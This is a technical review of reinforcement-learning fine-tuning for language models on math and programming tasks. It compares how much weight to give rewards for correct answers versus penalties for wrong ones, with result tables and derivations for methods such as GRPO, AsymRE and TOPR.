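Zhu and colleagues trained models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. In one run the model learned only from its correct answers, and in another only from its wrong ones. They compared both with GRPO and with PPO, an older method in which a second network estimates the baseline. They tested the models on MATH's 5,000 test problems and two small sets from American school competitions, AIME 2025 with 30 problems and AMC23 with 40. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose pretraining included a great deal of mathematics.

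| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
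| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training only by penalizing wrong answers raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, to within a point of GRPO. Training only by rewarding correct answers did nearly as well on MATH and scored highest on AMC23 and AIME. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the reward-only model solved about 285 fewer MATH problems than the starting model. The penalty-only model solved as many as the starting model on MATH and AMC23, so it needed fewer attempts to find right answers but did not extend the range of problems it could eventually solve. On AIME, it solved two more problems than the starting model.

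Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern. It fell quickly under success-only training, stayed close to its starting level under failure-only training, and ended in between under GRPO and PPO.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can either reason at length before answering or reply directly. With long reasoning, it scores 94.5 on MATH at pass@1. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode to see which signal would bring out this existing ability. Failure-only training reached 94.0 at pass@1 and 98.0 at pass@64, while GRPO reached 93.9 and 98.2. Success-only training failed to improve the model and lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewards reinforce whatever the model already does most in that mode, even if it could do better. But GRPO also rewards correct answers and did about as well as failure-only training, so the problem seems to come from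 leaving out penalties. These results give no sign that rewards do harm when combined with penalties.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on both successes and failures but giving successes a weight of 0.1 had the best or equal-best MATH score at every number of attempts up to 64. It is unclear how much of this is due to the weight, because no run used equal rewards and penalties with otherwise identical settings. GRPO and PPO also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The runs trained on only successes or only failures omitted that penalty because they performed better without it.

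Performance also declined noticeably when training with penalties alone continued for hundreds of gradient steps, while the weighted version remained stable. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training with penalties alone might serve as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. In the conference version of their paper, they add Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from outside the Qwen family, and claim that penalties alone improve its pass@k too.

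### Starting models that need both signals

Tang and colleagues repeated the single-signal runs on three starting models with a different set of mathematics problems. They compared these runs with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability and skips groups whose answers all receive the same reward. The scores in the table are averages over three mathematics tests, a science test and a programming test.

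| Starting model | Successes only | Failures only | DAPO | Successes weighted 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves, but less than with both | Improves, but less than with both | 36.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Guesses answers without reasoning | Drifts into garbled text | 44.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gets worse | Gets worse | 60.1 | 60.9 |

On Qwen3-8B-Base, success-only training shortened the answers until the model gave only a final number, with no working. Training reward fell sharply at first, then recovered as the model got better at guessing. Under failure-only training, the reward fluctuated without lasting progress. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to penalties that keep moving probability away from likely tokens, until irrelevant tokens become likely enough to appear.

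The third model is the most informative because it shares its pretraining with the first model in the table. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by a much larger model. Training on either signal alone improved the first model but damaged the third, so pretraining can't be the whole reason why one signal sometimes suffices. Fine-tuning had already taught the third model to reason at length, so there was less ability left for a crude signal to bring out, and more that it could damage. Training it only on failures still led to better results on new problems than training it only on successes, although reward on the training problems was lower.

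Part of the conflict with Zhu and colleagues may come from the length of training. Tang and colleagues sampled answers to 512 prompts at a time, divided them into mini-batches of 32, and trained for 300 steps. If each step covers one full batch, that makes 4,800 updates, whereas penalties alone had begun to fail after hundreds in the earlier study. Each batch was also used for 16 updates instead of four, and the later ones used answers from a slightly outdated model.

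Training systems usually generate answers with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In these runs, that difference also grew when training only penalized failures or gave them a larger weight, which may make long runs unstable.

A small amount of reward seems to prevent the worst of this. The version with successes weighted 0.1 beat DAPO on all three models, including the one that produced gibberish when trained with penalties alone. This result needs some caution. Tang and colleagues tested every model every five steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same five tests, so a run that later collapsed could still score well.

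Xiong and colleagues claim the opposite, that successes are nearly enough. In their minimalist study, a simple method that trains only on the model's own correct answers came close to GRPO. It learned faster at first but fell behind later, as entropy dropped. The conflict with the results above is small, because success-only training trailed GRPO by just 2.2 points on MATH at pass@1 in the first table and was ahead on the two smaller tests. The main disadvantage of success-only training appears only when the model is given many attempts.

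### How much extra penalty

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the advantages of either successful or failed answers multiplied by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Larger weights on successes made training reward rise faster, lowered entropy and shortened answers. Larger weights on failures had the opposite effects. Doubling the weight on successes gave similar training curves to halving the weight on failures, so the ratio mattered more than the size of either weight, as expected with an Adam-type optimiser. The best ratio of success weight to failure weight was 0.5.

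That figure isn't directly comparable with the weight of 0.1 in the earlier study. Tang and colleagues scaled advantages from which the group's mean reward had already been subtracted, so a ratio of 0.5 gives failures twice the total weight of successes on every prompt. Zhu and colleagues scaled raw rewards, so their balance depends on the solve rate $p$:

$$\frac{\text{positive mass}}{\text{negative mass}}=0.1\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

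The table puts the published settings on this common scale, including those from the training runs of Decugis and colleagues.

| Setting | Sign balance at $p=0.25$ | Sign balance at $p=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards and penalties, no baseline | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, successes weighted 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Tang and colleagues, best ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decugis and colleagues, 7B model | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
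| Decugis and colleagues, 32B model | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 63% of MATH test problems before training and about 76% afterwards. If its solve rates on the training problems were similar, the overall sign balance in the weighted run (the total weight on successes divided by the total weight on failures) rose from about 0.17 to 0.32. The recommended weights of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore differ by much less than a factor of five in practice. But on hard problems, the weight of 0.1 gives successes almost no influence.

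Decugis and colleagues studied sign balance mainly on programming problems. Their smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, was first fine-tuned (SFT) on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained on about 25,000 programming contest problems. In their AsymGRPO runs, entropy collapsed when the penalty divisor $\delta$ was above 1 and rose when it was below 1. Across their methods, entropy after training followed the ratio of a success's advantage to a failure's.

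They link the collapse to correct answers being more alike than wrong ones. After removing the main direction of variation, they found that the internal features of correct answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as correlated as those of wrong answers. Rewards therefore repeatedly push the model in a few directions, while penalties push it in many. They suggest that small models need more penalty because their correct answers rely on a few brittle patterns. Once correct and wrong answers are about equally varied, they recommend giving rewards and penalties equal mass.

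The scores support extra penalties less than the recommended settings might suggest. This table compares equal masses with $\delta=0.5$ on the 7B model. LiveCodeBench is a programming test. Neither AIME set appeared in the reinforcement learning data.

| Test | Equal masses, pass@1 | $\delta=0.5$, pass@1 | Equal masses, pass@100 | $\delta=0.5$, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
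| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 81.4 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 68.3 | 66.0 |

Extra penalties raised pass@1 on three of the four tests and lowered pass@100 on all four. This reverses the pattern in the first study, where penalties preserved performance at many attempts. Most of the differences are small, and the standard deviations on AIME pass@1 are between three and five points. The run with extra penalties took 40,000 steps to reach its best result on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 20,000 for equal masses. A $\delta$ below 1 puts extra weight on easy prompts, which may have lowered pass@100.

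Another comparison in the same study tests the theoretical equality more directly. Plain REINFORCE, with no baseline estimated from the group, scored 29.4 on LiveCodeBench v6 at pass@1, eight points below the version that subtracts the group's mean. The paper uses the name both for rewards of 1 and 0 and for rewards of 1 and −1, so it is unclear which signal was too strong. With either set of rewards, the average update points in the same direction as it does with the mean subtracted, yet the result was much worse. The equality holds only approximately here because these runs allowed answers to be up to 30 training steps old.

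Because the best balance seemed to change during training, Decugis and colleagues proposed a schedule called FADE. Training starts with equal masses, and penalties grow only when entropy $\hat H$ drops below a target $H^*$:

$$\delta=\text{clip}\big(1+\hat H-H^*,\ 0.3,\ 1\big)$$

With a target of 1.0, for example, an entropy of 0.6 gives $\delta=0.6$ and penalties 1.7 times their normal size. On LiveCodeBench v6, FADE scored 40.7 at pass@1 and 68.2 at pass@100, compared with 37.4 and 62.5 for fixed equal masses. Most of this gain probably comes from the extra weight FADE gives to hard prompts rather than from sign, since a fixed method with equal masses and a similar emphasis on hard prompts reached 40.3 and 66.0.

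The 32B model's run used a chosen value of 0.8, but the published score tables include no AsymGRPO result at that size. The largest runs, on a 35B model that fixes bugs in real software, varied only the weighting of prompts. The claim that larger models need less extra penalty therefore rests on two models that differ in pretraining as well as size.

### Which parts of a wrong answer to penalise

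GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, even the reasonable ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that this can limit the rise in the probability of correct answers, or even lower it. They traced the effect to tokens that right and wrong answers share, and weakened the penalty on the tokens that contributed most to it. This improved mathematics scores in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

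This is compatible with the finding that penalties alone raise the solve rate, because the solve rate adds up the probabilities of all correct answers. A penalty can lower the probability of one correct answer that resembles a mistake while raising the total probability of the others. Penalties may therefore appear harmful in a study that tracks the likelihood of given answers but helpful in one that samples new answers.

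Tang and colleagues instead grouped tokens by probability. They took the most or least likely fifth of the tokens in right or wrong answers and multiplied their advantages by 5 or 0.2. Stronger penalties raised entropy when applied to likely tokens and lowered it when applied to unlikely ones, as the softmax calculation predicts. Rewards showed the reverse pattern, since reinforcing unlikely tokens spread probability out.

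One method gives extra weight to the two kinds of token that raise entropy, unlikely tokens in right answers and likely tokens in wrong ones. It doubles their advantages at first, then returns them to normal over 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score on three mathematics tests was 48.3 with DAPO, 50.8 when either kind of token alone got extra weight, and 53.2 when both did. In this experiment, right and wrong answers contributed equally once the extra weight was on suitable tokens in each.

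Another way to choose tokens is by their influence on the final answer. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, compute the loss on the final-answer tokens, $\mathcal L_{\text{ans}}$, and measure how sensitive it is to each earlier token's input vector $e_t$:

$$s_t=\left\|\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t}\odot e_t\right\|_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. The method rescales the logarithms of these scores into weights between 0.5 and 5 that average about 1. A typical wrong answer therefore keeps roughly its usual total penalty, but more of that penalty falls on influential tokens. The tokens of the final answer get the maximum weight.

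Pala and colleagues applied these weights to only the correct answers, only the wrong answers, or both. All versions still trained on both kinds of answer. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Answers with token weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| Correct only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Wrong only | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Both | 58.2 | 58.8 |

Weighting tokens in wrong answers helped both models, while weighting tokens in correct answers did little or slightly hurt. In the middle of a solution, the weights were higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Pala and colleagues suggest that the weights in wrong answers mark where the reasoning failed, while a correct solution depends more evenly on many steps. They did not check the marked tokens against known errors. Part of the gain may also come from the extra penalty on the final answer,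 which can be applied without knowing where the reasoning went wrong.

The evidence is fairly thin in places. The largest single gain, on AIME 2024 with the 8B model, is from 33 to 43 correct answers out of 90 attempts. The experiment also does not show whether wrong answers need more total weight. It shows that the same amount of penalty can help more when it is better targeted, which may be why studies that penalise every token equally find such different limits.

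### Questions without a single right answer

Outside mathematics and programming, answers often can't be checked automatically, so graded rewards replace right-or-wrong marks. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two signals on medical questions in Chinese with Qwen3-8B. The model wrote four answers to each question. Answers with at least the group's mean reward counted as positive and the others as negative, so a decent answer could be penalised because the other three were better.

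The reward combined four scores: format, word overlap with a doctor's answer, similarity in meaning to that answer, and reasoning quality as judged by a language model. On the tests, a language model judged the response itself, using a different set of instructions. RJUA contains questions about urology, and CMD covers many medical fields.

| Training | RJUA, word overlap | RJUA, judge | CMD, word overlap | CMD, judge |
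|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (GRPO) | 0.312 | 0.744 | 0.186 | 0.649 |
| Positive only | 0.293 | 0.738 | 0.147 | 0.783 |
| Negative only | 0.327 | 0.702 | 0.194 | 0.544 |

Negative-only training ranked first on word overlap in both datasets and last with the judge. Both gaps are large on CMD, so the two measures would lead researchers to opposite recommendations. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which rewards improve answer quality and penalties improve variety and relevance. But overlap with a single reference answer is a weak measure of variety, and a judge may favour a particular style.

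They then tried a range of fixed weights, reporting word overlap and similarity in meaning but no judge scores. On RJUA, the best results came from weighting failures five times as heavily as successes, a sign balance of 0.2. Two pairs of success and failure weights had that ratio, 0.2 and 1 and also 1 and 5, and both beat equal weights. On CMD, the same two pairs scored 0.754 and 0.793 for similarity, compared with 0.787 for equal weights. The best similarity there came at a ratio of one to ten, and the best word overlap at one to twenty or with penalties alone. The advice to use one to five therefore applies only to RJUA, and only to two of its measures.

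These figures are also quite noisy. The study gives two values for GRPO's word overlap on RJUA, 0.312 and 0.301, which differ by nearly as much as some methods differ from each other.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that no fixed ratio suits all of training. Their method multiplies the weight of positive answers by the current entropy divided by the starting entropy, so rewards weaken when the model's output becomes too predictable and strengthen when it becomes too random. FADE also shifts the balance toward penalties when entropy falls, but it does so by raising the penalties. Zeng and colleagues' method kept entropy and answer length stable, but its average score on RJUA was only slightly higher than that of penalties alone (0.664 compared with 0.662).

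### Whether Qwen2.5-Math would improve under any reward

The strongest results for penalties alone come from a model that seems unusually easy to improve. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Random rewards raised its accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH by 21.4 points, and rewards for wrong answers raised it by 24.1, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. In all the successful runs, the model more often worked through problems by writing code, an approach that had already worked well for it before training.

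Random rewards cancel out on average, so the first training step on fresh answers should not push the model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards largely to clipping, which in later steps favours what the model already tends to write. When MATH accuracy rises after failure-only training, the gain could likewise come mostly from bringing out an existing habit, and little from the information that particular answers were wrong.

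A different explanation is that the model had memorised the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the MATH sample. It completed the rest word for word for more than half of the problems, but for none on a newer test. On arithmetic problems generated after the model's release, it improved steadily only with accurate rewards. In reply, *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (2025) argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination, and that clipping makes the model more certain of its answers in such runs.

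The larger gain from random rewards weakens the 12.5-point gain on MATH from penalties as evidence that wrong answers teach reasoning, though the training and test settings differed. The idea that training brings out abilities a model already has also fits Tang and colleagues' results on two related models. The same signal helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which still had abilities to bring out, and harmed the version in which fine-tuning had already brought them out.

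The idea that any reward would improve the model explains the difference between success-only and failure-only training less well. The two should then have similar effects, but at 256 attempts they differed by 5.7 points on MATH. Contamination cannot explain the gains on AIME 2025, because that competition took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. Pass@1 there rose from 6.1 to 10.0 with failure-only training and to 11.6 with success-only training, though on only 30 problems.

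Results from other models help a little. Decugis and colleagues saw the entropy changes in their sweeps on programming tasks, using a 7B model that had first learned to reason through SFT. The Llama result from Zhu and colleagues is the most relevant, because random rewards had usually failed in that model family. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues included a run with random rewards, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on knowing which answers were wrong.

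### How the number of attempts changes the verdict

On MATH, success-only training beats the starting model with one or two attempts and loses to it from four attempts onward. The starting model overtakes it between four and eight attempts on AMC23, and between eight and sixteen on AIME. Researchers who reported only pass@1 could fairly conclude that rewards are nearly sufficient, while those who reported only pass@256 could conclude that rewards do harm. In the open-ended experiments, the ranking also changed with the number of answers sampled. With one answer per question, Zeng and colleagues found that penalties alone beat a fixed weight of 0.1 on successes. When they kept the best of eight answers, the weighted version came first on both measures they reported.

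Sampling settings can matter as much as the number of answers sampled. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.6, which raises each token's probability to the power of 1/0.6 before rescaling. A token that was 90 times as likely as another becomes about 1,800 times as likely. They also dropped the least likely tokens. Decugis and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Heavy penalties tend to make unlikely tokens more common, and a low temperature hides most of that damage. It also reduces variety in a model that rewards have already pushed toward fewer answers. This may be partly why, with many attempts per problem, extra penalties helped in the first study and slightly hurt in the second, though nobody has tested the same trained models under both settings.

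A change in pass@k can also come from the weighting of prompts, with no change in sign balance. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, study training that aims directly at pass@k. For a single prompt, its gradient is that of pass@1 multiplied by

$$w_k(p)=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The two aims can therefore conflict only across prompts. With $k=8$, a prompt with a solve rate of 0.1 has a weight of 3.8, and one with a solve rate of 0.5 has a weight of 0.06. Because the two prompts share parameters, a step might raise the first solve rate to 0.12 and lower the second to 0.47. Average pass@8 would then rise from 0.78 to 0.82, while average pass@1 would fall from 0.300 to 0.295. Barakat and colleagues prove that such conflicts arise when the hard prompts that gain weight interfere with the rest.

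The bug-fixing runs on the 35B model show the effect of changing prompt weights while keeping the two masses equal. Decugis and colleagues describe the share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts as roughly proportional to $k^{-b}$, so a larger $b$ means that extra attempts help more. The starting model had $b=0.39$, so doubling the attempts removed about 24% of the remaining failures. Training with the group mean as baseline lowered $b$ to 0.34, which reduced the share removed to about 21%. A version that gave more weight to hard prompts kept $b$ at 0.39. If pass@k flattens after reinforcement learning, the cause could therefore be too little weight on hard prompts, which adding penalties would not necessarily correct.

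## Experiments with answers from older or other models

Most of the runs described so far penalised mistakes that the model had made recently, but training systems can't always use such recent answers. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) points out that scoring an answer can take minutes or hours when it involves running code, using the web or asking a person. Strictly on-policy training also discards each answer after one update, although generating answers takes a lot of compute. Reusing old answers, or using another model's, avoids these problems but changes how heavily a trainer can safely penalise mistakes.

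### When the baseline stops cancelling

Suppose a prompt has one right answer and one wrong one, each a single token. An older copy of the model gave the right answer with probability $m=0.25$, and the trainer keeps using that copy's answers while the current solve rate $p$ rises. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the baseline is $b$. Rewarding the right answer raises its logit in proportion to $1-p$, and penalising the wrong one raises it in proportion to $p$. The average push on the right answer's logit is therefore

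$$m(1-b)(1-p)+(1-m)\,b\,p=m(1-p)+b\,(p-m)$$

When $p=m$, the term containing the baseline vanishes, which is the on-policy equality. Once the model has moved, the baseline matters.

| Current solve rate | Baseline 0 (rewards only) | Baseline 0.25 (mean reward of old answers) | Baseline 1 (penalties only) | Fresh answers, any baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
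| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The push fades as the model learns if training uses only rewards. It never fades if the mean reward is the baseline, and it grows if training uses only penalties. At a solve rate of 0.99, the model makes the mistake once in 100 attempts, but the mistake still makes up three quarters of the stored answers. Training therefore penalises it 75 times as often as it would with fresh answers.

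The extra pushing does no harm on this prompt, because only the right answer can gain probability. With a full vocabulary, however, penalising an answer the model would never give causes squeezing, and it also changes parameters that the model uses for other prompts.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* proves that there are only two ways to keep the best policy stable under updates of this general form. One is importance sampling, which weights each answer by its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. For long answers, this ratio is a product of thousands of factors and varies greatly. The other is to add a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model and match the baseline to it.

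### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal and colleagues study a simpler remedy, which leaves the old answers uncorrected and lowers the baseline. Their method, asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), gives each answer the advantage

$$A(y)=r(y)-(\bar r+\delta)$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the answers sampled for the prompt. A negative $\delta$ strengthens rewards and weakens penalties, and they suggest a value of about −0.1. Their reasoning is that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, which it might never have produced itself.

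They prove where training ends for a single prompt with a finite list of answers, each with its own logit. If the baseline $b$ is below the mean reward $\bar r$ of the sampling model $\mu$, the policy converges to

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)\,(r(y)-b)-\tau\big)}{\bar r-b}$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Several answers can survive, and the new policy's mean reward is at least as high as the sampling model's. If $b$ equals $\bar r$, only the answer with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)$ survives, barring ties. Above that point, the outcome also depends on the starting model.

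The denominator $\bar r-b$ is the average advantage, which is the positive gradient mass minus the negative. The threshold is therefore where the two masses are equal. With old answers, the usual default of equal masses puts training exactly at the threshold for collapse.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives an example in which training on another model's answers settles on the second-best answer. Three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampling model produces them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With the mean reward of 0.58 as the baseline, the pushes on their logits are −0.17, +0.13 and +0.04. The second-best answer gets the largest upward push because the sampling model produces it more often than the best one.

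By the formula above, the best answer survives only if $b$ is below 0.4, so lowering the baseline a little would not save it. With $b=0$, the policy converges to 83% second-best and 17% best. If the trainer then samples new answers from this policy and repeats the process, the best answer's probability relative to the second-best grows by 25% each round, and it becomes the more likely answer in the ninth. With $b=-1$, this takes 18 rounds. A low baseline preserves good but rare answers, but it slows learning.

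Arnal and colleagues found the same trade-off in a bandit simulation, where a policy chooses repeatedly among options with different rewards. The simulation had 100 options, and the sampling policy's mean reward was 0.54. As the baseline rose towards 0.54, the final policy's reward improved to about 0.89, compared with 0.999 for the best option. At a baseline of 0.54, the policy abruptly went from choosing many options to choosing only one. They then ran 40 rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy. Policies trained with baselines of 0.5 or less ended with higher rewards than those with baselines just under 0.54, and policies with baselines of 0.54 or more never recovered.

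The language-model runs used Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and competition-style maths problems. The copy that wrote the answers was up to 250 training steps out of date. Training accuracy tended to rise as $\delta$ approached 0 from below, and test accuracy showed a weaker version of the same trend. At $\delta=0$, both collapsed at the very end of training, and at larger values they collapsed earlier. In a repeated test with Llama 8B, all seven runs with $\delta=0$ collapsed, while training with $\delta=-0.1$ was more stable. The model also learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with the lowered baseline than with GRPO, although Arnal and colleagues say firm conclusions need more testing.

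The change that prevented collapse is small. In these runs, right answers scored +1 and wrong ones −1. At a solve rate of 0.25, an offset of −0.1 raises a right answer's advantage from 1.5 to 1.6 and weakens a wrong one's from −0.5 to −0.4, so the sign balance rises from 1 to 1.33. An offset of −0.5 would remove the penalty on wrong answers at this solve rate. Accuracy generally fell as the offset moved further below zero, so mild penalties probably still helped.

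*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares AsymRE with GRPO on seven maths tests under off-policy training. AsymRE averaged 48.4 and GRPO 46.4. AsymRE led by nine points on a 500-problem sample of MATH, but GRPO led on AMC23 and both AIME sets.

Later papers write the offset with different signs, which makes it easy to reverse the recommendation by mistake. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* both subtract a positive number from the mean, which agrees with the original. Decugis and colleagues add the offset, as the original does, but they say that Arnal and colleagues recommend +0.01 and list the method among those biased towards negatives. Following that description would raise the baseline, and the original runs collapsed when the baseline was raised.

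### The lowered baseline as imitation

There is another way to read the lowered baseline. If the trainer subtracts $\beta$ from the mean reward of $K$ answers, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\frac1K\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\;-\;\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The AsymRE update has two parts. The first is ordinary REINFORCE with the mean reward as the baseline, and the second is SFT on every sampled answer, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* interprets the SFT part as a pull towards the older policy, the same kind of KL penalty as in PMPO. In a group where every answer is wrong, AsymRE with an offset of −0.1 gives each answer an advantage of +0.1. This makes sense as imitation of the older policy, but is hard to describe as learning from successes.

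*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* also connects this imitation to pessimism, a principle from research on learning from fixed datasets. Stored answers provide little evidence about the quality of answers that the sampling model rarely gave, so a model that moves towards those answers may be relying on an overestimate. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, lowering the baseline has the same effect as training against an opponent who chooses the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. The trained model should then do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas the guarantee for a mean baseline requires data that cover every policy the model might adopt.

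That guarantee doesn't apply directly to the original experiments. It requires a KL term in the reward, which Arnal and colleagues left out, and an offset that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. But it does explain why a small offset might be enough when there is plenty of data.

If the benefit comes from staying close to the sampling model, other ways of keeping the trained model close to it should also work. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* tested several on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Plain REINFORCE collapsed. GRPO was stable, and a version with clipping but no importance ratio performed almost identically, so GRPO's stability came from the clipping. Widening the clipping range from 0.2 on each side to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up learning without harm, except when all the answers came from the initial model. Discarding some of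 the wrong answers, or giving high-reward answers extra weight, worked about as well as the wider range.

### Capping the weight of old mistakes

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, object that lowering the baseline achieves stability by discarding information. As long as any answer has a negative weight, the loss has no lower bound. Only setting the baseline to the lowest reward guarantees a bound, and that removes every penalty. Arnal and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this. In their proof the probabilities converge, but some logits keep growing forever unless the baseline is that low. This growth makes no difference for a single prompt with its own logits, but it may well matter in a language model, which uses the same parameters for every prompt.

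Le Roux and colleagues keep the penalties and make them fade. Their method, TOPR, gives right answers their full weight and multiplies the weight of wrong ones by a capped importance ratio:

$$w(y)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the reward is positive}\\ \min\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x),\,1\big)&\text{if it is negative}\end{cases}$$

In the two-answer example, the old model made the mistake with probability 0.75. Once the current model's probability of making it has fallen to 0.01, the mistake's weight is 0.01/0.75, or about 0.013. Multiplying this weight by the mistake's 0.75 share of the stored answers gives 0.01, which is how often the current model would make the mistake. Right answers keep their full weight because weighting them by the same ratio would leave a good but unlikely answer with almost no reward.

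Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 answers to each GSM8K training problem, then trained it on them for one pass, with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Naive REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, but eventually most of the model's output was degenerate. PPO soon stopped improving because most answers moved outside its clipping range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training with the same loss on right answers alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy. Penalizing wrong answers helped mainly on problems where the model rarely or never found the right answer.

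Part of this gain came from formatting. The scorer counted a response as invalid if it lacked the words "The answer is". Of the four methods, only TOPR greatly reduced invalid responses. Learning to finish an answer in the required form is useful, but it is not evidence of better reasoning.

The best balance seems at first to contradict AsymRE. Le Roux and colleagues built two datasets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% right answers and one with 50%, and varied the baseline $b$. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a share $s$ of right answers in the data, the effective share of right answers is

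$$\tilde s=\frac{s(1-b)}{s(1-b)+(1-s)(1+b)}$$

Accuracy peaked in both datasets when this share was around 10% to 20%, and it dropped markedly above 50%. In the half-right dataset, a baseline of 0.7 gives right answers a weight of 0.3 and wrong ones a weight of 1.7, for a share of 15%. AsymRE collapses well before the baseline gets that high. TOPR can start with such heavy penalties because they shrink as the mistakes become unlikely, so the effective share describes only the first updates.

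Favoring wrong answers also helped when the researchers did it by selecting data instead of changing the baseline. They sampled 64 answers per problem, kept only the first right one and filled the rest of the batch with random wrong ones. After several rounds on GSM8K, this reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in early rounds on MATH, where right answers were scarce.

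They also tested which half of the formula mattered. Capping the ratio for right answers too worked about as well as TOPR when right answers were common, and its best result was slightly higher. But it failed when right answers were rare, because their probabilities fell along with everything else, which lowered their weights. An ordinary, uncapped ratio matched TOPR under default settings. With 60% wrong answers and much looser limits on gradient size, it damaged the model, and bad responses rose from 12% before training to 31% by the end.

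One limitation is that the ratio applies to the whole answer. If the average log-probability per token of a 200-token answer falls by 0.025, the ratio drops below 1%. The answers in these experiments had at most 512 tokens. In a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, a fall of 0.0005 per token would be enough, so the penalty might vanish before the model had learned much from it.

### Fading with distance from the current model

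Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, make the penalty depend only on how unlikely an answer is for the current model. They call this quantity remoteness, $D=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and for text they average it over tokens. Right answers keep their full weight, and wrong ones have the weight

$$\omega(D)=\exp\!\left(-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{D-D_0}{c}\right)\right)$$

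where $D_0$ is the threshold at which the fading begins, and $\lambda/c$ sets its speed. With a threshold of 1 and $\lambda/c=1$, a wrong answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.05 keeps about 14% of its penalty. TOPR is a special case in which the sampling model's probability sets the threshold. Averaging over tokens should make the fading less abrupt for long answers.

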